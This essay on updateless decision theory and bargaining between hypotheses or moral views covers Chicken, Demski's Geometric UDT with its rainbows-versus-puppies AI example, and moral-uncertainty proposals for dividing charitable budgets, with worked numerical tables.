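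In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin allow the prior to change when an agent thinks of a possibility it had missed. They use the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice believes the other driver predicts her policy and will swerve if he expects her to keep going whatever he does. She loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she alone swerves and nothing if he swerves, so she adopts the policy of never swerving. Then she sees him keep going, and it occurs to her for the first time that he may be a crazy driver who never swerves.

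A *closed-minded* agent sticks to her policy and may crash. An *open-minded* one asks what probability she should have given to crazy drivers at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best with that prior. Her expected loss is 10 times that probability if she never swerves and 1 if she is ready to swerve, so she swerves if the probability is above one tenth.

An ordinary driver who foresees this can keep going on purpose to make her think of crazy drivers and swerve. Macé and colleagues show that in general no policy can be both best by the revised prior and safe from such tricks, and they prefer the first. In the comments on Demski's essay, one of the originators of the idea adds that an agent might also revise its prior by reflecting on how priors ought to be set.

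Soto doubts that any rule will settle when an agent should let its acts depend on what it learns. Doing so can help it respond well to its circumstances, but others may exploit that dependence. An updateless agent, which doesn't do this, is stuck with whatever it believed when it fixed its policy. For example, two drivers who each start out confident that the other will give way may both commit to keeping going, and crash. Soto therefore expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments.

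Yudkowsky replied that updateless agents don't need to avoid information, since for them learning means responding to news as their past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the past self still has to decide in advance which news to respond to, and that different priors will lead to different answers. Yudkowsky's reply refutes the idea that updateless agents must be afraid to learn, but it doesn't help an agent whose past self wanted something foolish.

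### Hypotheses as parties

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) replaces the fixed prior with a bargain between hypotheses about one's true values. Demski imagines an AI that is updateless but has to learn whether humans value rainbows or puppies, which are equally likely. The AI will find out which is right within seconds of being switched on. If humans value rainbows, filling the universe with them is worth 100. If they value puppies, filling it with puppies is worth only 90, because puppies are harder to make.

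If only what happens in the actual world counts, UDT recommends learning, because following the evidence has an expected value of 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows and 45 for always making puppies. This fits *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025), which proves that refining one's values before acting has positive expected utility under broad conditions.

The trouble comes from values that Demski calls *nosy neighbours*, which also count what would have happened in the other world. If puppies are what matters, then puppies in the world where humans value rainbows matter too. This needn't mean that the other world is real. Somebody in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, or people might care about patterns that exist only in mathematics. If both worlds count equally, the policies compare as follows:

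| | Value if rainbows are right | Value if puppies are right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always make rainbows** | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| **Always make puppies** | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| **Follow the evidence** | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| **Do the opposite** | 100 | 90 | 95 |

UDT now recommends making rainbows everywhere, even after the AI has learned that humans value puppies, so the AI no longer gains anything by finding out what humans value.

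Demski proposes that the agent take as its default what it would do if it updated on its evidence. It then picks the policy that maximises the product of its hypotheses' gains over that default, as in the Nash bargaining solution. Each hypothesis gets at least what it would have got under the default.

But in this example the hypotheses have nothing to trade. Let *s* be the amount of rainbow-making across the two worlds, from 0 (no rainbows in either world) to 2 (only rainbows in both). The rainbow hypothesis gets 100*s* and the puppy hypothesis gets 90(2 − *s*), so any change that helps one hurts the other. The default, *s* = 1, is therefore already Pareto-optimal. Geometric UDT keeps it, which gives an expected value of 95 instead of 100. The choice of default protects the puppy hypothesis, and bargaining adds no further protection.

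Because the default is Pareto-optimal, it maximises a weighted sum of the two values. The weights are about 47 per cent for rainbows and 53 per cent for puppies, which make all four policies equally good. Demski calls such weights a "fair prior", as opposed to the honest prior of 50 per cent each. The two priors are close here, but plain UDT would switch from all rainbows to all puppies if the honest probability of rainbows fell from 50 to 47 per cent.

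### Giving the hypotheses something to trade

Now suppose each world is better suited to making the other world's good, as the branches of the *P*-lover and the *S*-lover were:

| | Could make this many rainbows | Or this many puppies |
|---|---|---|
| **World where humans value rainbows** | 60 | 100 |
| **World where humans value puppies** | 100 | 60 |

Each rainbow or puppy counts as 1 if it is the right thing to value. Following the evidence yields 60 under each hypothesis. If the AI instead makes puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world, it yields 100 under each. The gain is 40 under both hypotheses, and no other policy gives a product of gains higher than the resulting 1,600.

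With even odds, plain UDT also recommends the swap, which has an expected value of 100, against 80 for making rainbows everywhere. But if the rainbow hypothesis has a probability of 70 per cent, making rainbows everywhere is worth 0.7 × 160 = 112, so plain UDT recommends that instead, while geometric UDT still recommends the swap. Demski also considers giving likelier hypotheses more weight in the bargain. Raising each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability makes the AI produce a few rainbows in the rainbow world as well, and the values become 104.8 for the rainbow hypothesis and 92 for the puppy hypothesis.

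If humans turn out to value puppies, the swap leaves them in a world full of rainbows, and the 100 puppies they got in exchange are in a world that doesn't exist. They will think this a good deal only if they care about that world as much as their own. Anyone who refused to pay Nesov's predictor will want to refuse the swap too.

### Replies to Geometric UDT

One reader thought plain UDT gave the right answer in the rainbow example. If it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world the good is in, the reader asked, why not make the one that is easier to make? Demski answered that this would be correct if people half-valued rainbows and half-valued puppies. But if they value only one and don't know which, making only rainbows risks a catastrophe that the AI could have avoided. He argued that Geometric UDT is better by one's true values, whatever they are.

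That claim is too strong. If rainbows are right, plain UDT gives 200 in the original example and Geometric UDT gives 100. Demski's proposal guarantees that people do at least as well by their true values as they would have done with an AI that simply learned. People might reasonably give up some expected value for this guarantee, but they would be doing so for security. Later in the exchange, Demski seems to accept that the case for having an AI learn our values depends on our not being nosy neighbours to ourselves.

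Other readers would avoid the problem by changing the AI's goal. One suggested that people want the AI to follow a good process for working out what they value, not to bet on an unknown right answer. Another proposed asking the AI to match the pattern it observes locally, so that what it would have done in other worlds doesn't count. Either change would make the bargain unnecessary, but the second assumes that people don't care about other worlds, and Demski thinks they may.

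Demski himself points out a more technical flaw. Suppose the second example also includes one hypothesis on which statues are good and one on which they are equally bad. The swap doesn't affect statues, so both new gains are 0, and the product of all four is 40 × 40 × 0 × 0 = 0. The default also scores 0, so geometric UDT is indifferent between the default and a swap that benefits two hypotheses and harms none. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no Pareto improvement exists, and Demski expects this to be common when machine learning supplies the hypotheses. He suggests requiring agreement only from a "winning coalition" that very probably includes the true values, but doesn't say how to choose it.

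A commenter noticed that the product can also be misleadingly high when two hypotheses both lose. In the second example, making nothing leaves each of them 60 below the default, and (−60) × (−60) is 3,600, which is higher than the swap's score. Nash's solution avoids this by excluding outcomes that leave anyone below the default.

How to divide the prior into parties is harder to settle. If the parties to Nesov's deal are "heads" and "tails", each concerned only with its own result, paying leaves tails $100 below the default, so the bargain rules it out. Demski conceded in 2024 that the branch that pays has nothing to gain, and could only hope that the payment might form part of a larger deal. If the parties are instead the rainbow and puppy hypotheses, each of which gives the coin even odds and has a use for money, both expect to gain from a policy of paying, so they agree to it. Whether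 the bargain allows paying therefore depends on how the prior is divided, even when the coin, the sums and the agent's probabilities stay the same.

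## Whether gains from trade justify dividing an agent

In Geometric UDT, what the hypotheses could agree on depended on how the agent divided its prior between them. People who feel torn between aims or moral views sometimes divide themselves on purpose, giving each aim or view a share of their time or money and letting the shares trade. Copies and stages of a person exist whether or not anyone treats them as parties to a deal, but these parties exist only because someone created the shares. Could the gains from trade between them be a reason to create them?

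### Saving the world or playing games

One example in the literature on Nash bargaining is about a person who wants partly to save the world and partly to play video games. There are five equally likely worlds, and the person will see which one they are in before deciding how to spend their time. An hour spent on saving the world does 1 unit of good in world 1, 2 units in world 2, and so on up to 5. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of time the person spends on saving in world *i*. Added up over the five worlds, the two aims get

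*S* = *p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅ and *G* = 5 − (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄ + *p*₅).

Suppose the person gives saving two thirds of the bargaining power and games one third. The obvious way to honour this is to spend two thirds of the time on saving in every world. The weighted Nash solution instead maximises *S*^(2/3) × *G*^(1/3), measuring gains from a default in which both aims get nothing:

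| | Saving | Games |
|---|---|---|
| **Two thirds of the time on saving in every world** | 10 | 1.67 |
| **Save in worlds 3 to 5, play in worlds 1 and 2** | 12 | 2 |

The second policy, the Nash solution, gives more of both. The part that wants to save the world gives up time where its efforts achieve little and gets more time where they achieve a lot.

Suppose the person never divides themselves and values a unit of saving at *w* units of play. An hour of saving in world *i* is then worth *iw* and an hour of play is worth 1, so the person saves whenever *iw* is above 1. If *w* is between one third and one half, they save in worlds 3 to 5 and play in worlds 1 and 2. This is the policy the two parts agreed on, as we should expect from the theorem that every efficient deal maximises some weighted sum.

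The undivided person would never have considered the two-thirds split. In each world, they put all their time into whichever aim is worth more there. The split only comes up once the person has divided themselves, as what the parts get if they don't trade. These are the values of the three policies for people who value saving differently:

| Value of a unit of saving | Two-thirds split | Bargain | Best undivided policy |
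|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 2.67 | 3.2 | 5 (always play) |
| **0.4** | 5.67 | 6.8 | 6.8 (save in worlds 3 to 5) |
| **2** | 21.67 | 26 | 30 (always save) |

The bargain is better than the split in every row, as any Pareto improvement would be. But it is never better than the undivided policy in the last column, because a person who can choose any policy can choose the one their parts would have agreed on. The gain from trade is the difference between the split and the bargain, so it gives a person who has already divided themselves a reason to trade. It doesn't justify dividing, because for that the bargain would have to be better than the undivided policy.

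Laibson's savers, by contrast, really will save too little if their selves make no deal, however we describe them. Someone who in fact drifts into working two thirds of the time, whatever world they are in, would also have a real default, which they could improve on by bargaining between their parts or by making a better plan.

### One player or five

The first bargain assumes that the part that likes games doesn't care in which world it plays. But someone who wants to play a game tonight is unlikely to be consoled by the thought that they would have played all night in some other world. A second version of the example therefore replaces the one player with five, each of whom has one fifteenth of the bargaining power and cares only about their own world. The Nash solution now maximises

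*S*¹⁰ × (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅).

To find the maximum, we can multiply each factor (1 − *p*ᵢ) by 10*i*, which doesn't change where the maximum is. The product then has fifteen factors, ten of them equal to *S*, and they always add up to 10*S* + (150 − 10*S*) = 150. A product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are all equal, so every factor must be 10. This gives 1 − *p*ᵢ = 1/*i*, so the person plays all the time in world 1, half the time in world 2, and a fifth of the time in world 5. The totals are 10 units of saving and about 2.28 of play.

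These six parties cannot gain from trade. Spending more time on saving in any world hurts that world's player, and spending less hurts the part that wants to save the world. Every policy is therefore Pareto-optimal, including the two-thirds split. The player in world 5 gets a third of the time under the split but only a fifth under the bargain. The Nash solution allows this loss because its default gives everyone nothing, whereas if the split were the default, the parties would have to keep it.

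Trading gained 2 units of saving and a third of a unit of play over the split when there was one player, but the same person in the same worlds has nothing to gain from it when there are five. An undivided person could also choose the new policy if they valued play in each world as the natural logarithm of the time spent on it. A little more play in world *i* would then be worth 1/(1 − *p*ᵢ) per unit of time, which equals the value of saving when 1 − *p*ᵢ = 1/*i*. Wanting some play in every world therefore amounts to having diminishing returns to play within each world.

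### Moral views with their own budgets

Philosophers have taken division most seriously as a way of handling moral uncertainty. The most popular alternative, to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*, treats the agent as a single planner. An act's choiceworthiness on a moral view is how strong the reasons for it are on that view. The agent averages an act's choiceworthiness across views, weighting each view by how likely they think it is to be right.

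Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025), think this planner gives bad advice about charity. Suppose Jane is 60 per cent confident in a view that favours deworming children abroad and 40 per cent confident in one that favours local soup kitchens. Each view rates its own cause five times as highly per dollar. If Jane spends *d* per cent of her money on deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is

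0.6(100 + 4*d*) + 0.4(500 − 4*d*) = 260 + 0.8*d*,

so she should spend all of it on deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues find it more intuitive that she should split her money 60 to 40.

On this account, Jane imagines a representative for each view, who owns a share of her money proportional to her confidence in that view. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with each other. If they make no contract, each by default spends its share on its favourite cause. In Jane's case, neither has anything to offer the other, so she splits the money 60 to 40. This split comes entirely from the initial shares, without any gain from trade.

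There is a gain in another of their cases. Jane is now equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people makes the world better, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is seriously wrong. These are the values of the ways she could spend her money:

| | Utilitarian view | Anti-natalist view |
|---|---|---|
| **All on fertility** | 10 | −10 |
| **All on contraception** | −10 | 10 |
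| **Half on each** | 0 | 0 |
| **All on malaria nets** | 3 | 3 |

Without an agreement, one representative funds fertility and the other funds contraception, so their efforts cancel out. Both do better if they agree to buy malaria nets. But if Jane averages the two columns, the nets score 3 and everything else scores 0, so she buys the nets without any contract. She risks wasting the money only if she gives the two views separate budgets.

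The bargain and the average can also lead to different choices. In a third case, ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another, and water is rising in both. The agent can block one shaft, which saves the animals in it and drowns the others, or block neither, which saves some of each. The agent is equally torn between Peter Singer's view that the animals count equally and Shelly Kagan's view that a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

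| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| **Save the giraffes** | 10 | 10 |
| **Save the canaries** | 20 | 5 |
| **Block neither shaft** | 16 | 8 |

The choice can't be split, so Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose that by default a fair lottery decides which representative chooses. The lottery is worth 15 in Singer's column and 7.5 in Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is better in both columns and is the Nash solution. A planner who weights the columns equally would instead save the canaries, which averages 12.5, while blocking neither shaft averages 12. A planner who gives Singer's column any weight between one quarter and three sevenths would also block neither shaft. The two planners disagree about how much each column should count, and trade plays no part in that disagreement.

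### Compromises, loans and wagers

Buying malaria nets is a compromise when the representatives of two views both fund it and it is neither's favourite project. If their budgets are equal and returns don't diminish, a representative gains when a dollar spent on nets is worth more than half as much to it as a dollar spent on its favourite, because the nets receive both budgets. An undivided agent who gave both views equal weight, and rated their favourites equally, would use the same threshold, because each favourite would matter on only one view and the nets would matter on both.

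Representatives of views with budgets could also make loans to each other. One with urgent projects might spend another's money now and repay it later. This brings back the problem between present and future selves, because the borrower may have a new emergency when repayment is due. The agent may also have lost confidence in the lender's view by then and cut its share. One person who controls all the budgets can enforce repayment, but is then acting as the planner.

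A wager shifts money according to how the world turns out, as the first bargain over games did. Representatives who disagree about the facts could also bet for the same reason Alice and Bob bet on the colour of the cake. But the representatives of a person torn only between values share the same beliefs about the facts, so they have no factual disagreement to bet on.

### Values with no common scale

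So far we have assumed that the undivided agent can compare the two aims. If there is no fact about how many hours of play a unit of saving is worth, we can't fill in the last column of the table about games. Kaczmarek and colleagues doubt comparisons between moral views for this sort of reason, and the problem of comparing aims is probably the best argument for dividing an agent.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, ran into the problem when it tried to compare helping chickens with helping people. Suppose a chicken is equally likely to count 1 per cent as much as a human or not at all. If we use a human life as the unit, a chicken is worth 0.5 per cent of one on average. Because a charity can help so many chickens for each dollar, most of the money should probably go to chickens.

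If we use a chicken's life as the unit instead, a human is worth 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second. Even if that number is only a billion, the average is about 500 million, so the money should go to humans. Open Philanthropy found the first method more intuitive but saw no clear principle for choosing between them.

Representatives who bargain don't need an exchange rate, because multiplying one view's values by ten doesn't change the Nash solution. But an undivided agent can also start without one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, discuss rescaling the views so that each one's values have the same spread across the available options, and then maximising the average. They tentatively concluded that at least one version of this approach was better than bargaining, although Kaczmarek and colleagues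 quote the published version as saying that bargaining is neither clearly better nor clearly worse.

An agent whose values have no common scale needs some rule for combining them, and bargaining is one candidate. The agent still has to judge how large each share should be and what happens without a deal. Open Philanthropy considered giving each view half the money and called this "blunt and unprincipled", although it thought the idea a useful starting point. The agent needs a rule and has to make these judgements whether or not there are gains from trade between its values.

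### Keeping one view from taking everything

Another objection to the single planner is that an unlikely view can determine what a person does if the stakes are high enough on that view. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, an essay for the Happier Lives Institute, compares this to one small part of a person bullying the rest. Imagine a donor who can use their money either to save a child's life or to fund a group that reliably converts someone to a certain religion. According to that religion, a conversion is worth as much as saving a billion lives. If the donor gives the religion a one in a million chance of being true, the conversion has an expected value of a thousand lives, so the planner funds the conversion.

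Under Plant's proposal, the donor would spend a millionth of their money according to the religious view and the rest according to the other views. He thinks we should treat any moral view we are almost certain is false this way, even if we would take a one in a million chance of saving a billion lives when the uncertainty is about facts. Others reply that if we act on tiny chances that a factual claim is true, we should do the same for moral claims.

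The limited budget protects the donor here. Bargaining without such a budget can fail to protect the donor, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show. Suppose a person is 99 per cent confident in a view on which act A is worth 1 and act B is worth 0, and 1 per cent confident in a view with the opposite values. If the default when bargaining fails is worth −200 on the first view and 0 on the second, the weighted Nash solution is to do B. The likelier view's representative accepts B, even though it is worth 0 on that view, because the default would be so much worse.

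Open Philanthropy also worried about missing exceptional opportunities. It imagined that a dollar could improve 1,000 years of chicken life, and that it valued a year of chicken life at 0.5 per cent of a human one. Each dollar would then do as much good as improving 5 years of human life, while its usual charities for people needed $500 to improve one year. Suppose a treatment for a rare disease could improve 2 million years of human life for $1 million. This is a thousand times better than the usual human charities, but at 2 years per dollar it is still worse than helping chickens. Open Philanthropy felt it should fund the treatment anyway.

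If a human-focused view had its own budget, that money would pay for the treatment. Representatives who foresaw such opportunities could also agree to send extra money to whichever view had an unusually good opportunity, just as the part that wants to save the world gets more time in world 5. But anyone who thinks the treatment is worth funding has already rejected the single scale on which chickens come first. They want to divide the money because of that judgement, and the trade only helps them act on it.

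Protecting each view can also remove the incentive to find out which one is right. Suppose a person is 60 per cent confident that poverty is the top priority and 40 per cent confident that something else is, and that further study would settle the matter. If they split their money in proportion now, they can expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of it to go to the right cause. If they studied the question first, all of it would. But by the person's own probabilities, each representative expects the same share of the budget either way, so neither has a reason to pay for the study. Plant acknowledges that it is hard to explain through internal bargaining why moral enquiry is worth paying for, and suggests adding some undecided representatives.

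### Fairness between views

Karnofsky (2016), a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, also appealed to fairness in *Worldview Diversification*. He used "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs and values that favours one kind of giving. He imagined people with different values making an agreement before they know how much money each will have. They might agree that anyone who becomes far richer than the rest will give some money to the others' favourite causes.

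If giving ten times as much to one cause does only twice as much good, the rich person gives up at most about half of what they could have achieved by their own values, and the others gain a lot. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and promise to split the winnings.

Between people, this is a real gain from trade, because each person would have their own values whether or not anyone proposed a deal. The argument may therefore give a rich foundation a reason to support causes that other people care about. It is much weaker inside one person who is unsure what to value, because a moral view can't make a deal or be cheated. A person who gives no budget to a view that turns out to be right has made a moral mistake, but hasn't broken a promise.

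Karnofsky's other main argument, from diminishing returns, doesn't depend on there being separate parties. Suppose one worldview is five times as good as each of nine others, and again ten times the money does twice the good. Spending everything on the best worldview achieves 5 × 2 = 10 units, while spreading the money evenly achieves 5 + 9 = 14. A single planner who could compare the worldviews would therefore spread the money too. Coefficient Giving still divides its resources between several worldviews, but a donor can do that without dividing itself into several decision-makers.

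People often want to split their money even when returns don't diminish, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that bargaining explains why. If each view's value rises in proportion to the money its cause receives, then under the Nash solution a 60–40 split is no better than a weighted coin toss for the whole sum. Most people who want to split their donations wouldn't be just as happy with the coin toss. Kaczmarek and colleagues can say that the representatives own actual shares of the money, so splitting is the default. That fits the intuition better, but it again relies on the shares rather than on anything the representatives gain.

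### How many views, and what default?

Anyone who divides an agent has to decide what counts as a separate view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each view's gain to the power of the agent's confidence in it, then multiply the results. Splitting a view into two identical ones and dividing the confidence between them doesn't change the solution, because *x*^0.3 × *x*^0.3 = *x*^0.6.

Kaczmarek and colleagues use the unweighted product, with confidence affecting only the default. The choice between the weighted and unweighted products matters here, though they regard it as unimportant for their purposes. Suppose Jane is 60 per cent confident in the utilitarian view and 40 per cent in the anti-natalist one. The default is now worth 2 to the utilitarian representative and −2 to the other. In the Nash solution, she spends about 12 per cent of her money on fertility and the rest on malaria nets.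 If she splits the utilitarian view into two identical views, each held with 30 per cent confidence, the default stays the same but the utilitarian gain enters the product twice. She should then spend about 21 per cent on fertility, although she has changed only how she lists her views.

If every worldview gets an equal share, the amount each cause receives also depends on how the worldviews are divided. Open Philanthropy considered two questions, whether to count animals and whether to focus on the long-term future, which together give four worldviews. If each got a quarter of the money, the two long-term worldviews would get half. But Open Philanthropy thought those two had nearly the same practical implications. If it merged them and split the money equally among the resulting three worldviews, long-term causes would get only a third.

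The default is even harder to settle. When people bargain, there is usually a fact about what will happen if they fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that moral views bargain only metaphorically, so there is no such fact. They suggest several candidates for the default, including doing nothing, the worst available outcome for each view, and a lottery that picks one view to decide. If doing nothing were the default in Jane's case, the same unweighted Nash solution would put all her money into nets.

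Kaczmarek and colleagues defend their default by comparing the representatives to people in a market, each of whom owns some property before trading. Prior ownership is natural in a market, but the comparison assumes that the views already have something like property rights over a person's money, which someone who doubts that the person should be divided will also doubt.

The size of the gain also depends on how many choices the views settle together. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give a sum of money either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally torn between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. In each cell, the utilitarian value comes first:

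| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| **Reduce extinction risk** | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| **Help homeless people** | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If the views' representatives bargain over each choice separately, they have nothing to offer each other, and the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each choice. Each view then gets an average of 0. If they bargain over both choices at once, the utilitarian representative concedes on killing, the other concedes on the money, and each view gets 9.

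A planner who gives the views equal weight on this scale reaches the same result even if she makes each choice separately. Letting two die loses 1 on the utilitarian view and gains 19 on the common-sense one, and reducing extinction risk has the same loss and gain with the views swapped.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that a bargaining agent has no principled way to decide how many choices to combine, since nobody can plan a whole life at once. Plant thinks this shows only that decisions are complicated in practice. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that an agent should bargain over whatever plans she can decide on now. Jenny can decide on both her choices together, so she gets the better result. Someone who could think about only one choice at a time would toss the coins, and might kill a person whom an undivided agent with the same values would have spared.
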